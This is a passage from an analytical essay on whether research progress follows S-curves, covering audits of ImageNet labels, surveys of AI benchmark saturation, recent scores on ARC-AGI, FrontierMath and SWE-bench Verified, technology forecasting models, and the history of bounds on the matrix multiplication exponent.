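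Flawed labels would set a real floor on the error rate. Russakovsky and colleagues checked the same number of test images by hand and found only 5 wrong labels, or 0.3%. Later audits of the validation images found problems with about 5% of labels, and sometimes more. Much of the gap may be due to the question asked. The original crowdworkers saw a picture and a proposed class and said whether the picture contained it. "Quill" can look acceptable until someone offers "feather boa" as an alternative. A label may also be correct but name only one of several objects, or one of two classes that mean the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

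### A new test set and a new set of labels

Hundreds of teams had tuned their systems on the same validation images for years, so the improvement might have come from fitting those particular images. Researchers had to rule this out before blaming the labels. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in a similar period to the originals, hired crowdworkers through the platform ImageNet had used and gave them the original instructions. They then tested models from the whole decade on the new images.

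Every model did worse on the new images, with drops of 11 to 14 points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking barely changed, and the scores followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did. They should have lost more if their gains had come from repeated tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

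They also stressed that each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. This result depends on the scale. From AlexNet to the best model of 2018, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones, but the log-odds rose by 1.32 on the old images and 1.20 on the new ones. The new scores are nearer the middle of the range, where the same gain in log-odds produces a larger gain in points. On either scale, around nine-tenths or more of the progress carried over to images that nobody had tuned on.

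Recht and colleagues had copied the original labelling process, so their test couldn't show whether models had learned its quirks. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) kept the old images and replaced the labels. They started with 19 models that proposed labels for each image. Five computer-vision experts had labelled 256 of the images, and the team used those labels to choose six of the models. Together with the original labels, the six models' proposals included 97% of the labels the experts had judged correct.

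The six models agreed with the original label for just over half of the 50,000 validation images, and the team kept those labels. Five crowdworkers judged each proposed label for the other 24,889 images. For animals, whose species can be hard to tell apart, the original label counted as a sixth vote. This process produced 57,553 accepted labels for 46,837 images. The team discarded the other 3,163, about 6%, because none of their proposed labels was accepted. Under the new scoring, which the team called ReaL ("reassessed labels"), a model is right if its first guess matches any accepted label for the image.

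The original labels scored only 90.02% on this measure. If the new labels are right, a model that always named a correct object would match the original label on at most about 90% of these images, and it could score higher on the old benchmark only by reproducing labeling mistakes. The ceiling is therefore much lower for top-1 accuracy than for top-5, because the four extra guesses can cover a second object or a common mistake. Noisy Student and BiT-L both scored slightly above 90.5% on the new labels, so they already agreed with the raters more often than the original labels did.

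Beyer and colleagues then compared gains on the two sets of labels. Among the weaker half of their models, each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the stronger half, it came with 0.51. Scores on the new labels are closer to 100%, where points are harder to gain, so this comparison also needs checking on the log-odds scale. From AlexNet to ResNet-152, log-odds rose by 1.02 on the original labels and 1.19 on the new ones. From ResNeXt-101 to Noisy Student, they rose by 0.69 and 0.51. On both scales, progress on the original labels had become a poorer guide to progress on the new ones.

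One reason is that the strongest models had learned which of several correct labels the original labelling process tended to choose, which raises the score without improving recognition. Most photographs of a desktop computer also contain a monitor and a keyboard. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the original label in about 30% of the images labelled "desktop computer", but Noisy Student matched it in 71%.

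The two teams' findings are compatible. A model that has learned the annotators' habits would keep most of that advantage on Recht and colleagues' new images, because annotators chose those labels in the same way. Beyer and colleagues also tested more accurate models, up to 88.4% rather than 82.9%. The ReaL labels have errors too, which may have lowered the strongest models' scores. Raters shown the models' remaining "mistakes" still judged some of them correct, though far fewer than under the original labels.

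### Counting the wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors directly in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used ResNet-50's predictions to estimate how often images of one class were labeled as another, and flagged the 5,440 validation images whose labels looked most doubtful. Five crowdworkers examined each image, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them chose it as the only correct answer. This confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the validation set.

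The errors were of several kinds:

| Crowdworkers' verdict | Images |
|---|---|
| The label predicted by the network was right | 1,428 |
| Both labels applied | 597 |
| Neither label applied | 293 |
| No majority for any answer | 598 |

Only the first group, just under 3% of all validation images, had an agreed replacement. The overall count is probably too low, because nobody examined the images that the method didn't flag.

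Correcting the labels left the ranking of models unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger models predicted the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the proportion of mislabelled images rose by 6 percentage points. This fits the finding of Beyer and colleagues that strong models learn the quirks of the labelling process.

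More recent audits roughly agree on the size of the problem. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports new labels for 625 of the 1,000 classes, made by annotators trained to avoid known pitfalls, and finds that about 5% of the images contain no object from any ImageNet class. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) introduces ReImageNet, a new annotation of the whole validation set that also marks where each object is and revises the class definitions. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a study of auditing methods, excluded images with several labels or no settled answer and was left with 30,908 of its 50,000 records, which suggests that nearly two-fifths of the validation set has no clear single correct label.

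Wrong labels can also end up in harder tests. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of images that earlier models got wrong, about half of them from ImageNet itself. Models fail on mislabelled images as well as difficult ones, so the collection includes both. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compares 5,464 of these images with the ReImageNet annotations and finds that 32% have no correct label. Across the whole of ImageNet-Hard, it estimates that between 36% and 44% of labels are wrong, depending on a correction for the accuracy of the AI system that checked the remaining images. A harder test is the natural way to look for progress that a benchmark no longer shows, but one built from model failures may have a much lower ceiling than the benchmark it replaces.

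### Entries, effort and missing failures

The late slowdown could still have come from people losing interest, and the organisers' records give only a partial check. Park and colleagues counted the entries in each contest:

| Year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 35 | 15 | 29 | 81 | 123 | 157 | 172 | 115 |

Participation peaked in 2016, when the gain in log-odds was the smallest since 2011. Participation then fell by a third, and the gain grew. A shrinking workforce would produce the opposite pattern, so in this respect the figures favour a dwindling supply of ideas or a ceiling in the test as the explanation for the slowdown.

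Entries are a poor measure of effort, however. The counts appear to cover the whole contest, which added object detection in 2013 and object detection in video in 2015, so the number of people working on classification may have peaked earlier. Teams also submitted several versions of the same system. In 2017 the winner entered five combinations of networks with errors between 2.25% and 2.27%, and all five of the runner-up's entries scored 2.48%. Nobody recorded the hours or computing time spent on each entry, so the marginal return to research can't be calculated from this series.

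The winning series also leaves out failures. ImageNet's results pages list losing entries, including a few that got almost every image wrong, but they can't include ideas that teams tried and dropped before submitting. The 1/n rule of the record-draw model can't be tested without those ideas. A single benchmark also can't show how common its pattern is. ImageNet became famous partly because a new method transformed its results, and a contest without such a change would have been less likely to attract eight years of records and a decade of audits.

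## How common the shape is across benchmarks and technologies

Three surveys look beyond ImageNet. One sorted about a thousand record series from AI benchmarks, another measured how closely the best systems' scores bunch together on 60 language benchmarks, and the third followed 25 technologies, including light bulbs, printers and car batteries. Long flat stretches are common in the record series and among the technologies. The language benchmark survey couldn't detect them because it used only scores from a single moment. It is much harder to say how often the flat stretches belong to an S-shaped curve, because only the technology survey compared S-curves with other shapes.

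### A thousand record series from one archive

Ott and colleagues assembled the largest collection, which covers 3,765 benchmarks for computer vision and language processing. They cleaned up data from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published benchmark scores. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Comparing shapes required longer series, so the team kept those with at least five records spread over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks (17%). These supplied 1,079 series, because researchers often score a benchmark in several ways and each measure has its own series.

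The team then used a self-organising map, a type of neural network that places similar curves close together. It produced three groups:

| Group | Series | Share | Typical course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% | Records keep improving throughout |
| Saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% | Results come close to their final level early, then barely improve |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% | Little improvement for a long time, then a steep rise |

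The method can't establish the three different histories that the names suggest. To make benchmarks with different measures comparable, the team rescaled each series to run from 0 at its lowest value to 1 at its highest, and stretched them all to the same length. This removes the levels at which a series started and ended, so a benchmark whose scores rose from 50% to 52% can look the same as one whose scores rose from 5% to 98%.

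Direction B from the opening example shows how much this matters. Its odds of success double every year, so its scores follow one logistic curve. The table takes five yearly scores from three parts of that curve and rescales them.

| Part of the curve | Scores (%) | Rescaled | Group it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 4 | 3, 6, 11, 20, 33 | 0, 0.09, 0.27, 0.56, 1 | Stagnation followed by a burst |
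| Years 3 to 7 | 20, 33, 50, 67, 80 | 0, 0.22, 0.50, 0.78, 1 | Continuous growth |
| Years 6 to 10 | 67, 80, 89, 94, 97 | 0, 0.44, 0.73, 0.91, 1 | Saturation or stagnation |

If every benchmark followed this same curve, a survey could still find all three groups. Which group a benchmark fell into would depend on how good systems already were when it was created and how long researchers had been reporting results on it when the survey ended. The 43% in the first group and the 35% in the second therefore aren't evidence for or against S-curves.

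There is no separate group for a complete S, flat at both ends. To illustrate other shapes, the team also picked out the ten series closest to each of three template curves, but none of these was an S either. One was a straight line, another made half of its total gain in the first of 49 steps, and the third was the mirror image of the second, with half of the gain in the last step. The team did not use the templates to sort the 1,079 series.

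Ott and colleagues note that a curve may go flat because methods stopped improving, researchers lost interest in the benchmark, or scores reached its ceiling. Their groups don't separate these causes. Loss of interest is a serious possibility, because researchers concentrate on a few benchmarks. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, as many papers used the most popular 22% as used all the rest. From 2019 onwards, many language benchmarks had no new records, and some had no new results at all.

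Gaps in the Papers With Code archive can also create flat stretches. To estimate how many records were missing, the team chose 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. The team read 365 of these papers, chosen at random, and found new records in 14. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 should contain one, but the archive had records from only 95, or roughly a third of the expected number. Because the estimate rests on 14 papers, the true coverage could be between about a fifth and a half. When a record is missing, two small improvements look like one large jump after a longer wait. If the missing results are recent, a benchmark that is still improving may appear to have stopped.

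The entry requirement works in the other direction because it excluded benchmarks that systems mastered within a year or in one or two leaps, and those that researchers tried a few times and abandoned. These are extreme cases of saturation and neglect, so a fuller count might have had more flat series, though nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

The team concludes more broadly that gains on a given task usually follow no clearly identifiable pattern and that bursts are hard to foresee. It suggests that some bursts come from methods first developed for other tasks. Convolutional networks, for example, spread from image recognition to text classification, and transformers later spread from language to vision. A benchmark's earlier scores contain no sign of a method that researchers are still developing for a different task. This is a reason to doubt forecasts based on a single series,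 regardless of how the series are sorted.

### Sixty language benchmarks and a saturation index

The records that Ott and colleagues analysed end in 2021, before most of today's language models were released. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked at 60 text benchmarks, most of which appear in the reports that AI developers publish with their models. They used the top five scores on each benchmark's leaderboard to test whether the benchmark could still separate those systems, but didn't trace how scores changed over the years.

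Their definition of saturation has two conditions. The top systems must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be close to the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. The team measures the first condition by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α)

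saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth-best and n is the number of test items. The denominator is the standard error of the gap, which is how much the gap would typically vary with a different sample of items. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with this error. The team calls saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

The exponent α reduces the influence of the test's size. With α = 1, every item counts in full. The team's default of 0.5 replaces the number of items with its square root, so 1,000 items count as about 32. The benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the team didn't want the largest to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

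This choice has a large effect on the index. For a benchmark of 1,000 items with a best score of 90% and a fifth-best of 88%, the two products in the formula are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056, which add up to 0.1956. With the discount, the standard error is √(0.1956/31.6), or 7.9 percentage points, so R is 2/7.9 = 0.25 and the index is 0.94 ("very high" saturation). Without the discount, the standard error is √(0.1956/1000), or 1.4 points, so R is 1.43 and the index is 0.13 ("low" saturation).

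Even at the lower figure, the two systems may not clearly differ, because the usual 95% level requires R to be at least 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. A benchmark can therefore have "low" saturation on this scale even when nobody can confidently rank its top systems.

The team gives details for five benchmarks. The last column below repeats the calculation from its figures without the discount.

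| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index with discount | Index without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

The first three have high or very high saturation with the discount, but only LiveBench stays at the threshold without it. LiveBench's top scores were around 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe it as a case of stagnation rather than a finished task. MATH-500 is a much more convincing example of saturation, with the best systems scoring between 98.2% and 99.2%, yet its index drops to 0.14 when all 500 problems count. The index doesn't distinguish stagnation from a finished task because it uses the best score so far in place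 of the ceiling.

The headline result, that 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation, depends on the default setting. When the team removed the discount, the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the count. Some allowance for extra noise is reasonable because leaderboards use different prompts and scoring rules, which also affect scores. But using the square root of the number of items is a convenient compromise that isn't based on any measurement of that noise.

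### Age, secrecy and who wrote the questions

Older benchmarks tend to be more saturated, though the raw trend is weak. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% had high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that chance could explain. When Akhtar and colleagues fitted a statistical model with many properties at once, age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation. The other was test size, with larger tests less saturated. The effect of test size is partly arithmetic, because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of items, so a larger test has a lower index even if the scores are identical.

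The way the team selected benchmarks may hide some of the effect of age. It required benchmarks from developers' reports to appear in at least five reports, and it needed a reasonably current leaderboard for each. If developers stop reporting a test once their models have mastered it, the sample will be missing the most saturated old tests. Old tests have also faced more generations of systems than new ones, so the effect of age partly reflects improvement in the systems. The team suggests that developers' repeated tuning against the same fixed test also narrows the gaps, but says its data can't establish the cause.

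Keeping test questions private appeared to make no difference to saturation, but the comparison included only 4 private benchmarks and 56 public ones, too few private ones to detect anything but a very large effect. The result is still plausible. Keeping questions private prevents developers from training on the answers, which makes a high score more believable, but a better system can still get every question right. For a similar reason, it isn't surprising that tests with free-form answers saturated about as much as multiple-choice tests.

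Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. Crowdsourced benchmarks had the highest saturation rates in the raw comparison, but they were also older. Multilingual benchmarks appeared less saturated than English-only ones largely because they were newer, with an average age of 33 months against 49. The team considered ARC-AGI, an expert-made test, unsaturated, but its later history shows how quickly such a judgement can go out of date.

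### ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified

ARC-AGI tests whether a system can work out the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle from a few examples. In conference slides on the saturation study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) use its first version as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough in system design can end. Scores on that version have since risen well above the earlier plateau. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has verified 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5, so the first version now meets both conditions for saturation far better than LiveBench does.

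Scores have risen more steeply on the third version, which places the system in interactive environments without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the best score at the March 2026 release as 0.50%. The foundation later reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The first gain of about 30 points took roughly four months and the second, of 32.5 points, took six weeks, which looks like the accelerating half of an S. If the score is treated as a success rate, the log-odds rose from −5.3 to −0.8 and then to 0.5, or by about one unit a month in both periods, so there is no slow start on that scale.

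Three results from two developers are too few to establish a straight line, and the last one depends on the test setup. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and records its actions. On the same day, the foundation tested Astra with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI, and it scored 99.9%. In log-odds, the change of harness raised the score by about 6.4 units, more than the 5.8 units between the best systems of March and September on the comparable figures. Combining the March and July scores with the 99.9% would produce an almost complete S, while the curve from the standard harness has only just passed the middle of the scale.

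*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025 to 97.6%, achieved by Astra, in September 2026. The test changed in between, so the first score is on the original 50 problems and the second is on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI introduced the corrected set in June 2026, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers.

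Most of the rise from 5% to 97.6% must reflect better systems, since correcting some of the questions couldn't turn almost complete failure into almost complete success. But the corrections could have changed the shape of the curve. If two-fifths of a test's answer keys reject the right answer, even a perfect system scores only 60%, so scores level off there. Repairing the keys then produces a sudden jump, even if systems haven't improved at mathematics. Not every error has this effect, and the share of faulty problems in Tier 4 may differ from the overall share. The first and last scores alone also don't show whether progress followed an S-curve.

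Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, in which systems repair faults in real software, as a case where a plateau came from faulty tests rather than a limit in ability. Each repair has to pass a set of automatic checks. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its models often failed, out of 500 in the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had checks that reject working solutions. If the checks on those 82 problems rejected every correct repair, a system that did not cheat would level off at about 84%.

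The actual ceiling is less definite. A correct repair may happen to match what the checks require, and the audit didn't cover the problems that models usually passed, so there may be more defects. A system can also exceed the honest ceiling if it remembers the official repair. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The strongest systems on ImageNet similarly gained points from its faulty labels by learning patterns in how the images were labelled. A late rise on SWE-bench Verified could therefore reflect better programming or better recall of published code.

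Such defects are common enough to affect any survey. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems with 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and test items that leaked into training data. The affected benchmarks were more saturated than the others, but they were also about 20 months older on average, and people have had more time to find faults in older tests.

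### Technologies that wait and then jump

Physical technologies avoid some of these difficulties. Measuring a lamp's light output per watt doesn't require an answer key, and engineers don't replace the unit every few years. Flat stretches are common in these technologies too. Sood and Tellis looked for the single S-shaped curve that the theory of technology life cycles predicts, but found long periods without improvement, broken by large steps. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, stagnated for many years while arc-discharge lighting improved every few years and overtook it. After almost 20 years, gas discharge improved substantially and regained the lead, so an investor who had taken its plateau for the top of an S-curve would have abandoned it too early.

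Sood, James and colleagues (2012) turned this pattern into a forecasting model in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. They collected 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies used for lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as dots per square inch for printers. Their "step-and-wait" model treats progress as sudden improvements separated by periods with no change. It separately estimates the size of the next step and the wait before it, combining the technology's own past with the typical behaviour of the others, so it can make a forecast even for a technology with a very short record.

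The estimated size and frequency of improvements vary widely between technologies. Incandescent lighting improved by about 12% per step, with an average of nearly 20 years between steps. Magnetic storage improved by about 42% every 15 months. Optical storage improved by a factor of about 3.6 per step, but the steps were almost 11 years apart on average. Its long-run growth rate was close to that of cathode-ray monitors, which improved in smaller steps every three and a half years, so five years without progress would have been normal for optical storage but unusual for monitors.

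To compare their model with others, Sood and colleagues withheld the last five years of data for each technology and tried to predict them. The table lists the median errors of models that used only past performance.

| Forecast | Shape it assumes | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (as in Moore's law) | Constant percentage growth | 0.45 |
| Gompertz | S-shaped | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-shaped | 0.28 |
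| Logistic | S-shaped | 0.27 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 |
| Step-and-wait | Irregular steps | 0.20 |

The Bass model originally described how new products spread among buyers. The team worked with the logarithm of performance, so an error of 0.27 means being wrong by roughly 31%, and 0.20 by roughly 22%. All three S-curves did worse than a forecast of no change. When the team added data such as a technology's year of introduction and its number of rivals, the step-and-wait model's error fell to 0.13, while the logistic model's rose to 0.31.

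This is the most direct comparison between S-curves and the alternatives in any of the surveys, and the S-curves did poorly. But the test is narrow, because five years is short for technologies that may go ten or twenty years between steps. A flat forecast will often be nearly right over that period, even if the technology follows an S-curve over a century. Part of the step-and-wait model's advantage came from technologies that were not improving. In the version with added information, its error was zero on five of the 25 technologies, including arc-discharge lighting and copper cable.

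None of the models predicted large changes well. Even the best of the eight models with added information was wrong by an average factor of about three for light-emitting diodes and more than two for laser printers. Step-and-wait was among the worse models for both. It describes how often jumps have occurred and how large they were, which helps with planning, but an average waiting time isn't enough to predict the year of the next jump.

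The steps may also reflect changes in products more than progress in research. Companies release improvements in batches, and Sood and colleagues note that production limits, regulation or agreements between competitors can keep product performance unchanged. Laboratory results might improve much more smoothly during those years. Steps in product performance are therefore compatible with either a smooth S or steady exponential growth in the underlying research. The team had no figures for research spending, so it couldn't check whether researchers were failing during the long waits or hardly anyone was trying.

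### Plateaus that end when someone tries harder

In some well-known cases, progress plateaued because makers put less effort into improvement. Home iceboxes improved dramatically once electric refrigerators began to compete with them, and makers of steam locomotives introduced major innovations after diesel-electric engines arrived. Gas lighting became so much better and cheaper to run that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young electricity company. In each case, competition led makers to improve the older technology more than its recent progress suggested was possible.

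Across the 25 technologies that Sood and colleagues studied, improvements were smaller and further apart when more technologies were competing, which doesn't support a general rule that competition speeds up progress. They had considered beforehand that rivals might either speed up each other's progress or divide a limited supply of money and researchers, and their result favours the second explanation. However, their count of rivals and the famous cases are different kinds of evidence. The count doesn't distinguish a minor alternative from a serious threat. The famous cases are remembered because the old technology improved in response to a rival, and technologies that faded quietly are written about less.

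Clayton Christensen's study of disk drives shows that even insiders struggled to recognise a limit. Data density rose steadily across the industry, but manufacturers disagreed about whether individual components had reached their limits. Some moved from ferrite recording heads to the newer thin-film heads, while competitors kept getting higher densities out of ferrite. Components often improved when their users least expected it. The manufacturers disagreed even though they knew their costs, their failed experiments and the physics of their products, none of which appears in a record series.

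If a supposed limit depends partly on how hard people are trying, a flattening curve isn't enough to choose between two research directions. A laboratory that gives up on a component will usually see no further progress from it, which seems to confirm the decision. Christensen could check this because competitors kept working on the component that others had abandoned. AI benchmarks sometimes offer a similar comparison, when one team keeps working on a method that most of the field has left. Such cases can't be seen in Ott and colleagues' groups, because these follow the best score on a benchmark from any method.

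### What the surveys agree on

In both surveys that followed results over time, one of AI record series and one of technologies, the best result often stood still for a long time, and some plateaus ended in a large improvement. The survey of language benchmarks used a single set of leaderboard scores, so it can't show whether the same is true there, though it found the top systems bunched closely on many tests. Long waits are partly a property of records, as the record-draw model showed. A flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that a direction is finished.

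The counts from Ott and colleagues don't give the chance that a stalled benchmark will start improving again. Of the 619 series in the two groups with long flat stretches, 241 (39%) ended in a burst, but the flat part comes before the main rise in that group and after it in the other. A better estimate would take every series that had gone, say, two years without a record and count how many improved in the following two years, with a separate result for benchmarks that researchers were still using. None of the three surveys did this.

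Both AI surveys also used stand-ins for a benchmark's real ceiling. One measured each series against its own final result, and the other used the best leaderboard score as an approximate ceiling. With either method, a benchmark appears to be at its limit whenever progress has paused, even though progress may resume, as it did on the first version of ARC-AGI. Estimating the real ceiling requires auditing the test's answers, which is slow even for one benchmark, let alone a thousand. Researchers did this for ImageNet, and OpenAI did it for part of SWE-bench Verified.

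A fair count of S-curves would need series that start near the bottom of the scale, keep the same tasks and test setup throughout, and have an audited ceiling and some record of effort. Each recent case fails at least one of these conditions. FrontierMath Tier 4 started at about 5%, but its problems changed. ARC-AGI-3 started at almost zero, but its scores cover only six months and depend heavily on the harness. ImageNet kept its classes fixed from 2012, but by then the best system already got 84% of the images right.

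## Records within a single line of research

Two long-running contests have kept the same task. Mathematicians look for faster ways to multiply matrices, the rectangular tables of numbers used in most scientific computing, and programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Neither contest relies on an answer key that could be wrong, and the idea behind each record is usually known. For matrix multiplication, mathematicians also proved how far one family of methods could go while others were still working on it. Nobody counted the effort behind either series of records, but economists did count it for computer chips, so the history of chips is a useful comparison.

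### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or n³ in all. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of n that any method can achieve, up to an arbitrarily small margin. It can't be below 2, because every method has to produce n² entries.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the method also works on large matrices by repeatedly dividing them into four blocks. Doubling the matrix size n then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, which gives the exponent ω an upper bound of log₂ 7, or about 2.807. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the bounds that followed. The table below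 shows some of them and a much lower bound that OpenAI announced in October 2026.

| Year | Upper bound on ω | Fall since the row above | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| | 3 | | School method |
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 0.1926 | Seven multiplications for a 2 × 2 product |
| 1979 | 2.7799 | 0.0275 | Approximate formulas with a vanishing error |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 0.2579 | Several products computed together |
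| 1986 | 2.479 | 0.0430 | The laser method |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.1035 | The Coppersmith–Winograd identity |
| 2010 | 2.3737 | 0.0018 | The fourth power of that identity |
| 2014 | 2.372864 | 0.0008 | Powers up to the 32nd |
| 2021 | 2.372860 | 0.000004 | A refined laser method |
| 2023 | 2.371866 | 0.0010 | Combination-loss analysis |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 0.0005 | A less symmetrical version of that analysis |
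| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.0002 | Better optimisation, partly by AI |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 0.1212 | Polynomial multiplication |

The series isn't S-shaped. It has large steps at irregular intervals, as many physical technologies do, and a long flat stretch. From 1990 to August 2026, the bound fell by a total of 0.0043, and the next step was 28 times as large as that total.

Towards the end of the flat stretch, even tiny gains took elaborate computation. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) used machine-learning techniques to search for better settings of the existing method, then refined the search with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that rewrites program code. Zadeh searched over 212,820 adjustable numbers and lowered the team's bound by another 0.00001776, to 2.37115924. For matrices with a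 million rows, that reduction saves about 0.02% of the operations, all else being equal. Zadeh's paper is dated 6 October 2026, four days after OpenAI's preprint, so it improved the old method's bound but did not set an overall record.

The size of a step can understate the value of an idea. The smallest fall in the table, in 2021, came from a general improvement to the laser method. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2020) reports that this improvement gives better results on almost any sufficiently large starting formula, yet a judge trained to predict the next record would have rated it close to worthless.

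### How the laser method works

The laser method builds on Arnold Schönhage's discovery that computing unrelated products together can be cheaper than computing them separately. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall (2014), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, give an example. Multiplying a column of 4 numbers by a row of 4 takes 16 multiplications, and multiplying a row of 9 by a column of 9 takes 9. Together they need only 17 instead of 25, provided the answer may contain an error that can be made as small as desired. Schönhage's inequality turns this saving into a bound on the exponent:

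16^(ω/3) + 9^(ω/3) ≤ 17

The left-hand side grows with ω, so ω must be below 2.55.

Strassen's laser method starts from a computation that needs few multiplications and contains several matrix products that share some variables. Combining many copies of it produces a very large number of larger products that also share variables. Setting selected variables to zero then removes some of these products and leaves the rest with no variables in common. Schönhage's inequality applies to the remaining products.

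Strassen's original starting computation has a size q, which can be any whole number, and costs q + 1 multiplications. After many copies, the method gives

4 × q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³

With q = 5 this becomes 5^ω ≤ 54, so ω < 2.479.

Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd found a better starting formula, now called the Coppersmith–Winograd identity, which first gave a bound of 2.3872. They then started from the "square" of the identity, which combines two copies of it. Some of the surviving products could merge into larger ones, which contribute more to Schönhage's inequality, and the bound fell to 2.3755. The cube gave no improvement, and the fourth power was too complicated to analyse by hand.

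Researchers later used computers to analyse higher powers. With the best choice of q, the fourth power gave 2.3730, the eighth 2.3728642, the 16th 2.3728640 and the 32nd 2.3728639. Progress clearly flattened, with successive falls from 2.3872 onwards of 0.0117, 0.0025, 0.0001 and then a few ten-millionths.

### A ceiling proved while the work went on

In November 2014, the same year as the 32nd-power result, Ambainis and colleagues proved that this sequence was close to its limit. Their paper gives two limits, each for a different set of methods.

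One limit, 2.3725, applies to the recursive procedure that Coppersmith and Winograd, Stothers, Vassilevska Williams and Le Gall had all used. The procedure analyses the square, then the fourth power, then the eighth and so on, but it can't reach 2.3725 at any power. The record was already 2.3728639, so the procedure could lower it by less than 0.0004.

The other limit, 2.3078, covers a much wider class that Ambainis and colleagues call the laser method with merging. This class allows powers other than 2, 4, 8 and so on, and other ways of merging the surviving products, as long as the final products share no variables. The 2.3078 limit is for the identity with q = 5, the version used for the records from the higher powers. Smaller values of q have lower limits, down to 2.2387 for q = 1, but those versions did much worse in practice. With q = 1, even the 16th power gave only 2.6312. The theorem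 doesn't apply to methods that start from a different formula or use products that still share variables.

Later work passed the narrower limit of 2.3725 but not the wider limit of 2.3078. Duan, Wu and Zhou were the first to pass it, reaching 2.371866 in 2023. This didn't contradict the theorem, because their combination-loss analysis kept combinations of products that the older procedure had discarded. Vassilevska Williams, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *New Bounds for Matrix Multiplication*, then reached 2.371552 with a further variant. From the 2014 theorem to Zadeh's result, the laser method covered less than 3% of the distance from the 2014 record to the wider limit. Progress had almost stopped long before the method came near that limit, so a proven limit can be a very poor estimate of where a research direction will level off.

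Limits that cover a wider class of methods are generally weaker. *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, 2018) considers essentially every way of extracting separate matrix products from powers of a Coppersmith–Winograd identity, for any q, and shows that none can give a bound below 2.16805. For someone choosing between research directions, the narrower limit of 2.3725 was the most informative about what the existing procedure could achieve in the next few years, but a fairly modest change to the procedure was enough to avoid it.

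### Getting past 2.3078

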